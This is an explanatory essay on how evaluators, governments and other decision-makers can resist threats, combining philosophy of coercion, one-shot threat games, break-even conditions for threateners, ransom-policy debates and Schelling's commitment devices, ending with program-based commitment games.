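# Refusing to yield to threats: how evaluators and decision-makers can resist coercion

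## What counts as a threat, and what is a refusal policy?

Coercion means controlling what someone does by force or by threats. Philosophers and lawyers study it mainly for its effects on freedom, consent and blame, while economists and strategists have studied it since the 1950s to find out when threats work. People whose job is to judge things, such as drug reviewers, auditors, examiners and courts, are natural targets, and AI systems now do some of the same judging. A refusal policy is a rule against yielding to threats, adopted before any threat is made, so that people have nothing to gain by threatening.

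Suppose a safety reviewer thinks a company's new product is unsafe, and the company tells her to approve it or face a lawsuit she cannot afford and phone calls to everyone who might employ her. *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia*, a 2007 report by US Senate Finance Committee staff, describes a similar case. According to the report, John Buse, then a professor of medicine at the University of North Carolina, voiced concerns in 1999 about GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia. As the trade bulletin FDAnews summarised it, company employees labelled Buse a renegade, complained to his superiors and threatened to sue. Buse said that one of them told his department chair that Buse could be liable for a $4 billion fall in the company's stock. The company then drafted a letter for him to sign, saying that he no longer worried about the drug's cardiovascular risk. GlaxoSmithKline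 called the accusations "absolutely false".

### Threats, offers, warnings and bribes

A threat is an announcement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target does as demanded. An offer is an announcement that the speaker will benefit the target if the target does as asked. A bribe is an offer to someone who has a duty to decide on other grounds, so money for a favourable safety report is a bribe, but money for a used car is not.

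Warnings are harder to distinguish from threats. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict*, distinguished them by the speaker's incentives. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much rather not. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms of the modern debate, looked at the speaker's reasons instead. His example is an employer who announces that the firm will close if the workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, describes three versions of this case. An employer who would prefer to stay open, and commits to closing only to frighten the voters, makes a threat. An employer who would close in any case, and says so only to inform them, gives a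 warning. Philosophers disagree about an employer who really would close but mentions it in the hope of swinging the vote.

The two tests give different answers for a vindictive threatener, who would be glad to do the harm once the target has refused. Their statement is a warning under Schelling's test but a threat under Nozick's, because they would be doing the harm in response to the refusal. Nozick's usage suits evaluators better, because the reviewer has to decide how to answer the company's demand whether or not its executives would enjoy revenge.

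The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* condenses Nozick's account to six conditions. In the reviewer's case, they are that (1) the company aims to stop her rejecting the product, (2) it makes a claim to her, (3) the claim is that if she rejects the product, the company will bring about a consequence that makes rejection less attractive to her than approval, (4) she finds the claim credible, (5) she does not reject the product, and (6) part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely. If she rejects the product anyway, the company has therefore tried to coerce her but has not coerced her. Most philosophers who discuss the point accept that result, while a minority count the attempt itself as coercion.

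### Worse off than what?

Threats and offers both have the form "I will do this to you if, and only if, you do that." "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the encyclopedia notes, from a pharmaceutical company. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than a baseline, which Nozick describes as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A passer-by who keeps her wallet does not normally get hurt, so the robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who declines to pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent's proposal is an offer. The reviewer normally rejects products without anyone ruining her, so a proposal to ruin her if she rejects one is clearly a threat.

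The word "normal" is ambiguous because it can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick gives the hard case of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if judged by what usually happens but a threat if judged by what ought to happen, and surely it is a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. A milder version of the problem can arise wherever pressure has become routine. For example, a ministry might cut an inspectorate's budget every year as punishment for awkward findings, then propose to spare it this year in return for a clean report. The inspectors would be unwise to treat this as a generous offer rather than a threat.

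Suppose a client tells an auditor that it will take its business elsewhere unless she softens a finding. She expected the contract to continue, so losing it would leave her worse off than she expected, but nobody has a duty to keep buying. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick's baseline, which is that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. Nozick's tie-breaker doesn't help much, because the customers would prefer the old prices, so it seems to turn every price rise into a threat. If the recipient's wishes always set the baseline, it would also be a threat to warn workers that they will be dismissed for shirking, or to warn people that their electricity will be disconnected if they don't pay for it.

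What decides the client's case, I think most readers would agree, is the demand.

Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes blackmail as tying a legitimate act to a demand it should not be used to enforce, as when someone who could lawfully report a crime offers silence in exchange for something unrelated. Similarly, a client may leave over the fee or the speed of the work, but a client who proposes to leave unless the evaluator changes an honest finding is making a threat, because the client has no right to ask for that change.

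The target's dependence on the threatener also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joan McGregor's view that the baseline distracts from bargaining power. On her account, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one that has no alternative if the stronger party controls whether the weaker one suffers some serious evil. An auditor who loses her only client may lose her livelihood, while an auditor with forty clients can absorb the loss of one.

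### Incentives and beliefs

Coercion changes a person's incentives, whereas persuasion and deception change their beliefs. If the company shows the reviewer a sound new trial, she should change her mind. If the trial is forged, she needs better checks on the data. If she gives in to a threat, she signs off on the product even though she still thinks it is unsafe.

Many tactics fall between honest reasons and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, guilt and exaggeration among them, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from related tactics is important and difficult. Bluffs are hard to classify because a bluffer deceives the target about what he will do, yet coerces her if she gives in. A single message can also combine an argument with a threat, as when a company's lawyers argue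 that a rejection is scientifically indefensible and add that they will sue. A sensible refusal policy applies to the threat of a lawsuit and leaves the reviewer free to weigh the argument.

### The one-shot threat game

We can model the reviewer's situation as a game that two sides play once, each knowing the other's interests. The company moves first and either demands approval or stays silent. If it demands approval, the reviewer yields or refuses. If she refuses, the company either carries out the harm or lets the matter drop. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

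| Course of play | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | 0 |
| Demand, reviewer yields | +5 | −2 |
| Demand, reviewer refuses, company lets it drop | 0 | 0 |
| Demand, reviewer refuses, company carries out the harm | −1 | −10 |

The reviewer loses 2 if she yields, because she has to sign something she believes is false. The company loses 1 in legal fees and bad publicity if it ruins her, and by then it has already lost the approval.

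Solving such a game starts with the last move. There the company gets −1 if it carries out the harm and 0 if it drops the matter, so it drops the matter. The reviewer can foresee this, and she refuses because she gets 0 for refusing and −2 for yielding. The company can foresee her refusal, so it gains nothing by making the demand. If making the demand lowers its payoff even slightly, it does better to stay silent.

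The answer would be the same if the harm to her were 1,000 instead of 10. The company would lose 1 by ruining her, and if that is enough to stop it, the amount she would suffer makes no difference.

Another pair of plans looks stable. The company plans to make the demand and ruin anyone who refuses, and the reviewer plans to yield. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution concept. But the company avoids the harm of carrying out its threat only because the reviewer never refuses. A stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules this pair out because it requires each plan to be the best one at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems draws the same conclusion for one-shot threats between rational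 agents. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the revival of work on such games by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in the 1960s to Schelling's questions about how people bind themselves to threats.

All this assumes that the reviewer is certain about the company's interests. Suppose instead that she thinks the company will carry out the harm with probability *p*. Her expected loss is then 10*p* if she refuses and 2 if she yields, so she does better to yield once *p* passes 0.2. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.02. The size of the harm therefore matters when she is in doubt, and a frightening threat can work even when it is probably empty. But Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat can be so large that it is hard to believe.

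### Why threats work anyway

Real threateners often do carry out threats even when doing so hurts them, for two main reasons. One is that they have a reputation to keep, because others will infer their future conduct from what they do now. Suppose the company deals with many reviewers and gains 3 from showing them that it carries out its threats. Carrying out the harm now brings it 2 instead of −1, which is better than dropping the matter. The reviewer faces −10 if she refuses and −2 if she yields, so she now yields, and the company therefore makes the demand.

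The other reason is that the threatener gains from the harm itself. A rival may want the reviewer's job, or an executive may want revenge. It is not unusual for people to accept a loss to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair splits, even though a small share is worth more than none. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that rejecting an unfair split is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game.

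A threatener with neither motive can try to create one through commitment, a step that removes or penalises its own later option to act otherwise. The company might hand the lawsuit to an agent who earns a fee only by pursuing it and bears none of the wider losses. Or it might make backing down embarrassing by boasting in public that it never does so. In the game above, the penalty for backing down has to exceed 1, because with a smaller one the company would still rather drop the matter, and would incur the penalty without gaining anything.

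A threat is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out would be in the speaker's interest or beyond the speaker's control. This is narrower than Nozick's condition, which requires only belief. A successful bluff meets Nozick's condition but is not credible in this narrower sense. Some declarations are credible without further support. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody imagined Churchill had to recalculate the costs before saying that the British would fight on the beaches.

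### Refusal as a policy

The target can also make commitments, such as a refusal policy. In the original version of the game, the reviewer hardly needs one, since refusing is her best move anyway. The policy matters when the threat is credible and yielding looks like the better choice once she has received the demand. Governments and organisations sometimes announce a refusal policy publicly, for example towards hostage-takers, and it is then called a no-concession policy.

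A private resolution to refuse is a policy but not yet a commitment, because the reviewer can abandon it without penalty. By contrast, at Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a course grade once they had recorded it. A student could still threaten an instructor after that, but the instructor could not comply. Schelling found the same device in numbered traffic tickets that police officers could not erase. If an officer wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver, a threat could no longer make the officer withdraw the ticket. Schelling wrote that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the threat arrives. In both cases, before committing himself, the threatener must be able to see that the target will not yield.

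### Why evaluators make good targets

A ransom costs the family what it brings the kidnapper, but an evaluator's verdict is usually worth far more to others than to the evaluator. In the game, approval raises the company's payoff by 5 and lowers the reviewer's by 2. The gap could be much wider in practice. In Buse's account, $4 billion of stock value was at stake over one professor's opinion. A company in that position can afford to spend heavily on pressure, while a credible threat of fairly modest harm may be enough to sway the evaluator. The company could also pay a large bribe and still come out ahead.

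The reviewer's payoffs also leave out the people who will use the product. If she yields to avoid a loss of 10 and the false approval causes patients a loss of 50, yielding is better for her but bad for everybody else. Her employer therefore has reason to set the refusal policy for her and to share any loss she suffers by following it.

Publishing her verdict also makes a reviewer more exposed to threats, because the company can see at once whether she complied. Schelling noted that a compulsory secret ballot protects voters from coercion, because a voter cannot prove how she voted and a threatener cannot check. Outsiders who see the reviewer's published approval may have no way to tell that she signed it out of fear.

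## Why can refusing to yield prevent threats?

A company that expects a reviewer to refuse to yield may never threaten her, because making a threat usually takes some effort or risk, and carrying it out takes more. How firm she has to be depends on what the company stands to gain and lose. But her refusal will not stop a company that has already decided to ruin her.

### The threatener's break-even point

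Let *G* be the threatener's gain if the target yields, *k* the cost of making the threat, *c* the cost of carrying it out, and *q* the chance that the target yields. A kidnapper's *k* includes the abduction itself, while a company's may be no more than a lawyer's letter. Suppose the threatener punishes every refusal. He gains *G* with probability *q*, loses *c* with probability 1 − *q*, and pays *k* either way, so his expected profit is

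*qG* − (1 − *q*)*c* − *k*

This is positive only when

*q* > (*k* + *c*) / (*G* + *c*)

With *G* = 100, *k* = 10 and *c* = 20, the threshold is 30/120, or 25%. The threatener gains an average of 6 per threat if the target yields 30% of the time, and loses an average of 6 if the target yields 20% of the time. A target can therefore deter threats without always refusing. *q* is the threatener's estimate of how likely the target is to yield, though, so a refusal policy he doesn't believe in has no effect.

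The threatener incurs *c* only if he fails. *Credible commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, contrasts this with a promise, which is costly when it succeeds. The difference matters for evaluators because they may face bribes as well as threats. Someone who offers a bribe of 20 loses only *k* if the evaluator turns it down, so he breaks even if the evaluator accepts 12.5% of the time (10/80). An evaluator who gives in to either a threat or a bribe one time in five would therefore deter the threat but still attract the bribe.

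Changing one number at a time shows what the threshold depends on.

| Case | *G* | *k* | *c* | Threatening pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| Target haggles the demand down by half | 50 | 10 | 20 | 43% |
| Better security triples the cost of making the threat | 100 | 30 | 20 | 42% |
| Threatener is bluffing and never does the harm | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
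| Yielding is worth ten times as much | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 3% |

The last row is the worrying one for evaluators, because a lot can depend on their verdicts. At those stakes, threatening a reviewer is profitable unless she refuses more than 97% of the time.

Targets can also raise *c* by being ready to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, gives an example in which Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to do it. If making the threat costs her nothing, she breaks even when Bob yields a third of the time. If Bob would certainly respond by destroying $2,000 of her money, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500, and she breaks even only if he yields 71% of the time.

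### What refusal has to achieve for the target

Suppose a target loses 100 if she yields to a threat, and 300 if she refuses and the threatener carries it out. Yielding to a single credible threat saves her 200, but a policy of yielding may lose her more than a policy of refusing. If she always yields and receives twelve threats a year, she loses 1,200. She would lose the same amount by refusing four threats that were all carried out, so refusing leaves her better off only if it cuts the number of threats to below a third. If threateners carry out only half of the threats she refuses, she loses 150 per refusal on average, and the number only has to fall below two-thirds.

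*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, because it encourages others to make threats of their own. People tend to miss this when they look at a single demand. Ordinary bargains don't encourage threats in this way, because a reputation for making deals mostly attracts people with something to sell.

Refusing only some of the time can be worse than always yielding or always refusing. Suppose that every threatener has the costs in the original example, and that the target yields 30% of the time. Threatening her is still profitable, so she receives all twelve threats. She yields to some and suffers the harm from the rest, losing an average of 240 per threat, or 2,880 a year. If she yielded 20% of the time, she would receive no threats.

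Real threateners differ, so the number of threats would fall gradually as their target became firmer in refusing. Those with the most to gain and those who would lose the least by inflicting the harm would be the last to give up.

### When refusal cannot deter

Governments that refuse to bargain with hostage-takers rely on the same reasoning. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to study when a government would want to commit to refusing. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list the assumptions the policy depends on. Terrorists must believe the pledge, the government must know in advance how much it will lose by refusing, terrorists must gain only from winning concessions, and security spending must be high enough to make their operations fail. Sandler and Arce consider each of these assumptions doubtful in practice.

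Refusing to yield fails most seriously when the threatener profits from the harm itself. If carrying out the threat brings him a benefit of 15 instead of the cost *c* of 20, he makes 5 after spending 10 on the threat, even if the target is certain to refuse (*q* = 0). Sandler and Arce give the example of a fanatical group that wins publicity or martyrdom when negotiations fail, or even when its operation fails. The rival who wants the reviewer's job is in a similar position. Even if the harm brought him only 8, he would need her to yield just over 2% of the time to break even.

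Refusal also deters threats much less when threateners cannot tell who refuses, because their decision then depends on the share of all potential targets who yield. In the original example, if 80% of reviewers refuse, it isn't worthwhile to threaten any of them, so the other 20% are safe too. If only 70% refuse, it is worthwhile to threaten all of them, including those who will never yield.

Research on car theft offers a parallel. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that the police can trace it, and thieves cannot see which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that Lojack's availability was associated with a sharp fall in car theft, and that buyers received less than 10% of the benefit. They also note that visible precautions such as deadbolts may instead move crime on to people without them.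 By analogy, a reviewer whom everyone knows to be stubborn protects herself but may leave her colleagues more exposed to threats. If people who make threats cannot tell which reviewers are stubborn, a stubborn reviewer mostly protects her colleagues.

Kidnappers sometimes learn whom they have taken only after the abduction. According to The Spectator, this led to the death of Edward Dyer, a British hostage, in Mali in 2009. After receiving payment, his captors released the Canadian, Swiss and German hostages they had seized with him, and then killed him. Other kidnappers seem to choose their victims more carefully. The Prindle Institute cites a leaked diplomatic cable in which a hostage broker said the group he dealt with did not want Americans, presumably because the US government doesn't pay ransoms.

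A threatener may also not know about the policy, or not care about it. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) traced the income of spammers who falsely claimed to have compromising videos and demanded payment in bitcoin. The spammers took at least $1.3 million in 11 months and did not track which of their messages worked. Such a scheme can profit even if only a tiny fraction of recipients are frightened into paying, because the threats cost almost nothing to send and the sender never carries them out. One more person deleting the email doesn't change how many the spammers send.

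Judges have argued about whether robbers know or care about such policies. In *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court* (1997), a robber held a gun to a customer's back and told the restaurant's clerk to open the till. The clerk said she had to fetch a key, and opened the till only after he threatened to shoot the customer. The customer sued the restaurant. The Supreme Court of California held, by four votes to three, that a shopkeeper has no duty to comply with a robber's demand for property, partly because such a duty would encourage robbers to take hostages.

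The lower court had doubted that street criminals keep up with tort law. Justice Mosk, dissenting, doubted that they are rational decision-makers at all, and noted that the majority itself had called robbers unpredictable. Justice Kennard wrote that the ruling was unlikely to make employees refuse more often, since they are in the line of fire too. Her objection is more serious for the break-even condition because, if she was right, the rule did not change *q*, and even a well-informed and calculating robber had no reason to change his plans.

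Some evidence suggests that violent people respond to incentives. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijackings to kidnappings. But a metal detector is visible and stops weapons right away, whereas a refusal policy works only if the threatener anticipates how the target will respond.

### Who pays and who gains

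Even when refusal works perfectly as a deterrent, it doesn't help the person already being threatened. That person, who may not be the one who refuses, suffers any harm that follows, while the people who benefit never learn that they were spared. The California judges relied on *Boyd v. Racine Currency Exchange*, a 1973 Illinois case in which a robber threatened to shoot a customer, the teller refused to hand over the money, and the robber shot the customer. The Illinois court conceded that its ruling for the business might seem "harsh and unjust" to the victim, but it wanted to protect future customers.

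A reviewer who refuses to yield usually suffers the threatened harm herself, while other reviewers share the benefit of deterring threats. Each reviewer would like the others to stand firm but wants to remain free to yield in an emergency. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore describes resistance to extortion as a public good and predicts that people will leave it to others. If a profession relies on individual courage, its members will probably refuse less often than they would choose to as a group.

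The moral objection is that refusal sacrifices one person to influence how criminals will treat others. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* gives the example of a kidnapper who will kill your child unless you pay a modest ransom. If you have no other way to save the child, surely you must pay. Letting the child die to discourage future kidnappings seems monstrous.

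The usual reply is that future victims are just as real, although nobody can name them yet. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) treats the urge to rescue the known captive as a fact about psychology, not morality. It cites an estimated $125 million in ransoms over six years, which helped terrorist groups arm themselves and kill more people, and concludes that paying is likely to lead to more deaths. The philosopher Ole Moen, writing about a Danish family held by Somali pirates, likewise accepts that refusing to pay does people great harm but thinks that paying does more.

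This reply will not satisfy someone who believes that the captive has a right to rescue, which a government may not trade against the interests of others. Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, tries to settle the conflict by asking which policy people would choose before knowing whether they would be kidnapped. Finkelstein is not sure they would choose refusal, even though it makes everyone less likely to be a victim. Suppose that under a policy of paying, kidnappers take twelve people a year and all twelve come home, while under refusal they take three and kill all three. Refusal cuts kidnappings by three-quarters but raises deaths from zero to three a year. Many people would reasonably prefer to keep the option of paying for their release. If death is a hundred times worse than a ransom, refusal has to prevent more than 99% of kidnappings to be the better policy.

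Finkelstein adds that governments could deter kidnappers by raising the penalties instead. Reinhard Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate and extend in *Kidnapping model*, shows how large the penalties would have to be. In Selten's game, the family pays a low demand in full, offers only part of a higher one, and offers nothing if the demand is too high. The kidnapper does best to ask for the largest sum the family would pay in full. That sum is higher the more they value the victim's life and the likelier they think he is to kill. Suppose they value the life at 300 and would expect him to kill half the time if they offered nothing. The kidnapper's best demand then brings him 100 on average, before he allows for punishment. If the police catch one kidnapper in five, a penalty he considers worse than losing 500 is enough to deter the crime. If they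 catch one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 10,000. Heavier penalties would therefore help least in countries where prosecution is unlikely, as Finkelstein's example assumes.

Another proposal is to pay in secret while denouncing ransoms in public. The New York Review of Books' *The Case for Paying Ransoms* openly recommends this hypocrisy, and argues that it could have saved the British and American hostages whom the Islamic State beheaded in 2014. But the kidnappers know who paid them, and The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business* reports that news of easy profits travels quickly among criminals. Other kidnappers may therefore learn of a secret payment before the government's voters do.

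Howard (2017), in *Kidnapped*, opposes paying ransoms for a different reason. He argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it an obligation to pay, and that the danger of future kidnappings isn't serious enough to cancel that obligation. But he thinks the state's complicity in the injustices its money funds does cancel it, unless the state can offset those injustices. His argument also applies to evaluators. A reviewer who approves an unsafe drug under threat helps harm the patients who take it, whether or not her yielding encourages others to make threats.

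Unlike hostages, reviewers can also share much of their loss with others. Schelling suggested that a target who arranges beforehand to share the risk may become so visibly hard to hurt that nobody bothers to threaten her. If ten reviewers agree to split the losses from any retaliation, a loss of 300 becomes 30 each, which is less than the 100 that the threatened reviewer would lose by yielding. She then has no reason to give in, and her colleagues bear part of the loss in return for the protection they receive. This works for legal fees and lost income, but much less well for violence.

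## When will a threatener believe the refusal?

Anyone can announce that they will never yield to threats, even people who will give in as soon as they are frightened. A threatener therefore has to guess what the target will do once refusing becomes painful. By then, refusing can no longer prevent the threat, and yielding may harm the target less. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is not the best one to follow when the time comes.

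### A government that pledges not to negotiate

Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, credits Lapan and Sandler as the first to ask whether a government should commit itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. In Lapan and Sandler's 1988 model, the government moves first by choosing how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then weigh their chances of seizing hostages and of winning a concession, and decide whether to attack. If they seize hostages, the government either concedes or holds out. As Sandler and Arce describe it, the game can end in no attack, a failed attack, a concession or a refusal.

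When the government makes its pledge, it does not know whom the terrorists will capture, so it does not know how much it will lose by refusing. It may sincerely intend to refuse and then find that the captives are people it is not willing to lose. If terrorists can foresee this, they will doubt the pledge from the start.

Governments known for refusing to yield to terrorists have broken that policy. Sandler and Arce note that the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren taken hostage at Maalot in 1974.

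Better security can partly make up for a doubtful pledge. Suppose that an attempt to seize hostages succeeds with probability *s*, and that a failed attempt costs the kidnapper only the *k* he has already spent. The break-even condition then becomes

*q* > (*k*/*s* + *c*) / (*G* + *c*)

With the earlier numbers (*G* = 100, *k* = 10 and *c* = 20), the threshold rises from 25% to 33% if security foils half of all attempts. If security foils over 90%, kidnappers lose on average even when the government always concedes.

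Terrorists may also be unsure what kind of government they face. In Laster's own model, a strong government never meets demands, perhaps because voters would punish it, while a weak government will pay a kidnapper who would release his hostages in return. Both can say they will never give in, so a kidnapper learns very little from the statement alone. He needs to see something a weak government would find hard to copy.

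### How large a penalty?

Sandler and Arce suggest either a constitutional amendment or severe punishment of governments that break their pledge to refuse. An example shows how severe the punishment has to be. Suppose a target loses 100 by yielding, while the harm from refusing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 400 in each case. A target who has only promised to refuse yields whenever that harm exceeds 100, which is 75% of the time.

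Now suppose that breaking her pledge costs her a further *R*. She yields only when the harm exceeds 100 + *R*, so the chance that she yields is

*q* = (300 − *R*) / 400

The last column below uses the same threatener as before, who punishes every refusal.

| Penalty *R* | She yields if the harm exceeds | How often she yields | Threatener's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% | +60 |
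| 150 | 250 | 37.5% | +15 |
| 200 | 300 | 25% | 0 |
| 220 | 320 | 20% | −6 |
| 300 | 400 | Never | −30 |

A penalty of 150 halves the share of threats she yields to, but threatening her is still profitable. A penalty of 220 makes it unprofitable.

The smaller penalty leaves her worse off than no penalty. Without a penalty, she loses an average of 87.5 per threat, because she pays 100 to avoid any greater harm. With a penalty of 150, she loses about 172 on average, because she endures harms of up to 250, including those she would otherwise have paid 100 to avoid, and loses 250 by yielding when the harm is greater. The penalty of 220 would raise her average loss to 192 per threat, but a threatener who understands it has no reason to threaten her.

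If a threat does arrive, she will want to escape the penalty for yielding. Suppose the penalty is 220 and the threatened harm is 300. She refuses, because by yielding she would lose 100 plus the penalty, or 320 in total. Without the penalty, she would lose only 100 by yielding, so she would pay up to 200 to have it cancelled. A penalty that she can cancel herself therefore won't stop her from yielding.

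The example also assumes that the threatener doesn't select which cases to make threats in. Suppose he can recognise the worse half of cases, where the harm lies between 200 and 400, and makes threats only there. With a penalty of 220, she yields in 40% of those cases, so he profits again. The penalty now has to exceed 250 to make his threats unprofitable. If he can pick out the very worst cases, it has to be at least about 300.

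Real threateners often have some choice of this kind. Laster points out that the credibility of a government's pledge depends on which hostages the terrorists seize, and how many. A company might wait until its product reaches a reviewer whose contract is about to expire. A penalty large enough for the average case will fail against a threatener who looks for the exceptions.

### Why weakness can help

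A target can protect herself by arranging to be punished if she concedes. Schelling explained this with the paradox that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". Pressing someone is worthwhile only if she is free to concede.

His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, she has little reason to believe he would refuse a price between the two. But suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. By making the higher price worse for himself, he leaves the seller to choose between accepting $16,000 and losing the sale.

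Governments can benefit in the same way. Schelling wrote that if American negotiators are free to make the best deal they can, foreign governments may expect them to concede rather than break off talks. But if Congress has fixed the terms by law and clearly will not meet again in time to change them, the negotiators can hold their position.

Weakness makes a refusal more believable only when it is an inability to yield that the threatener can see. A reviewer with no savings can still sign the approval, and a lawsuit would hurt her more than it would hurt a rich colleague, so she is easier to threaten.

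The house buyer's commitment also has a flaw. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and say that she will otherwise sell for $16,000. The third party would then get nothing, so he does better to accept. Schelling's remedies were to bet with so many people that approaching them all would cost too much, or to use an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A reviewer who promises to forfeit money to a friend if she ever yields has chosen the wrong person, because the friend will probably release her as soon as she is in danger.

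### Ways to bind oneself

The most direct way to make a refusal believable is to give up the power to yield, as Yale's instructors did once they had recorded a grade. Time locks on bank vaults have the same effect, and Schelling noticed trucks with signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. He thought that a target's best defence was to act before anyone makes a threat, since a threat can't prevent what has already happened. A reviewer could file her findings before the company sees them. If they aren't ready, she could take an early step that commits her to the rest, such as publishing in advance which test results will count as a failure.

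This method fails if somebody else can still reverse the decision. If a dean can change a recorded grade, the student can threaten the dean. A robber who has not read the truck's sign may still attack the driver. For evaluators, another drawback is that nobody can correct a mistaken verdict. Allowing appeals on new evidence would solve that problem, but threateners could then target the appeals process.

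A legal ban on yielding works more like the penalty *R*, and its effect depends on enforcement. Suppose the law imposes a fine of 300 but the authorities discover only half of all payments. The expected penalty is then 150, which is too small in the example above. At that rate of discovery, the fine would have to exceed 400. The state must also be willing to collect it, and prosecutors may be reluctant to charge parents who paid to save their child. If kidnappers expect the authorities to be lenient, the ban will deter few of them.

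Schelling mentioned a law that would prevent ransom payments instead of punishing them afterwards. The police would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper had nobody to bargain with. He admitted this was perhaps impractical. It would also be rather cruel to the friends and relatives, who have done nothing wrong.

A target can instead delegate the decision to an agent with fixed instructions. Schelling imagined a buyer's agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. This works only if the threatener knows the instructions and cannot get them changed in time, for example by telephoning the board. The agent's own interests can also undermine the arrangement. Schelling noted that agents may care more about reaching an agreement than about its terms. A threatener may also be able to frighten the agent directly.

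Narrow instructions can help even when the agent has some discretion. Schelling described tariff negotiators who may discuss only cheese and cars, so they have no authority to respond if the other side threatens to raise an unrelated tariff. A safety agency could similarly tell its reviewers to consider only evidence about a company's product and to pass any talk of lawsuits or funding to its lawyers. The company could still threaten the agency's director, but the agency could protect one director more easily than every reviewer. Schelling added that rotating police officers, or assigning them in random pairs, protects them from threats as well as limiting bribes. Assigning reviewers at random would make it harder for a company to pick the most vulnerable one.

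Some targets stake their reputation on refusing. Schelling observed that national representatives can rule out concessions by arranging for critics to accuse them of appeasement over every small retreat. This works only if the audience knows both the original position and the outcome. A secret concession brings no disgrace, so a threatener may offer secrecy as part of the bargain. The target can also look for an excuse to give in. Schelling pointed out that someone who wants to retreat needs a way to reinterpret the original commitment, and that an opponent can help by supplying one. A government might call a ransom humanitarian aid, and a frightened reviewer might say that she had reconsidered the data.

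Schelling thought that committing to a principle is more convincing than committing to a number, because one number can look much like the next. If a union insists on $2.07½ an hour, the employer will wonder why it would not accept $2.02¼. For the same reason, "we never pay" is probably easier to defend than "we never pay more than $50,000." A public reputation for refusing also matters more to someone who expects many later threats, since giving in once would affect all of them.

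The last method is to be unreachable. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone he can't find, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the family. If the kidnapper learns this only after taking a hostage, the hostage may suffer even though no one received the demand. Evaluators can rarely be completely unreachable, because they need to receive evidence and answer legitimate questions. Keeping a reviewer's name confidential gives her some of the same protection until someone leaks her name.

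All of these methods are dangerous if the threatener has committed himself too. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a society where everyone treats an offer marked "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible promises. Similarly, a company that has bound itself to sue may meet a reviewer who has bound herself to refuse. Once the threat has failed, both would prefer to avoid the lawsuit, but they may be unable to agree on how, because each way out favours one side. A target who commits herself early and visibly is less likely to end up in this position.

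### When the committed party is software

People can read a program's code, but they can't read each other's intentions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on an idea Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code and then cooperates or defects on the player's behalf. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, because the other program would then defect. The players can therefore cooperate without trusting each other or ever meeting again.

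An evaluator could refuse threats by grading products with code that companies can read. For example, a program could take only a product's test results as input and return a grade. A company that reads the code can see that a threat would not affect the grade the program returns.

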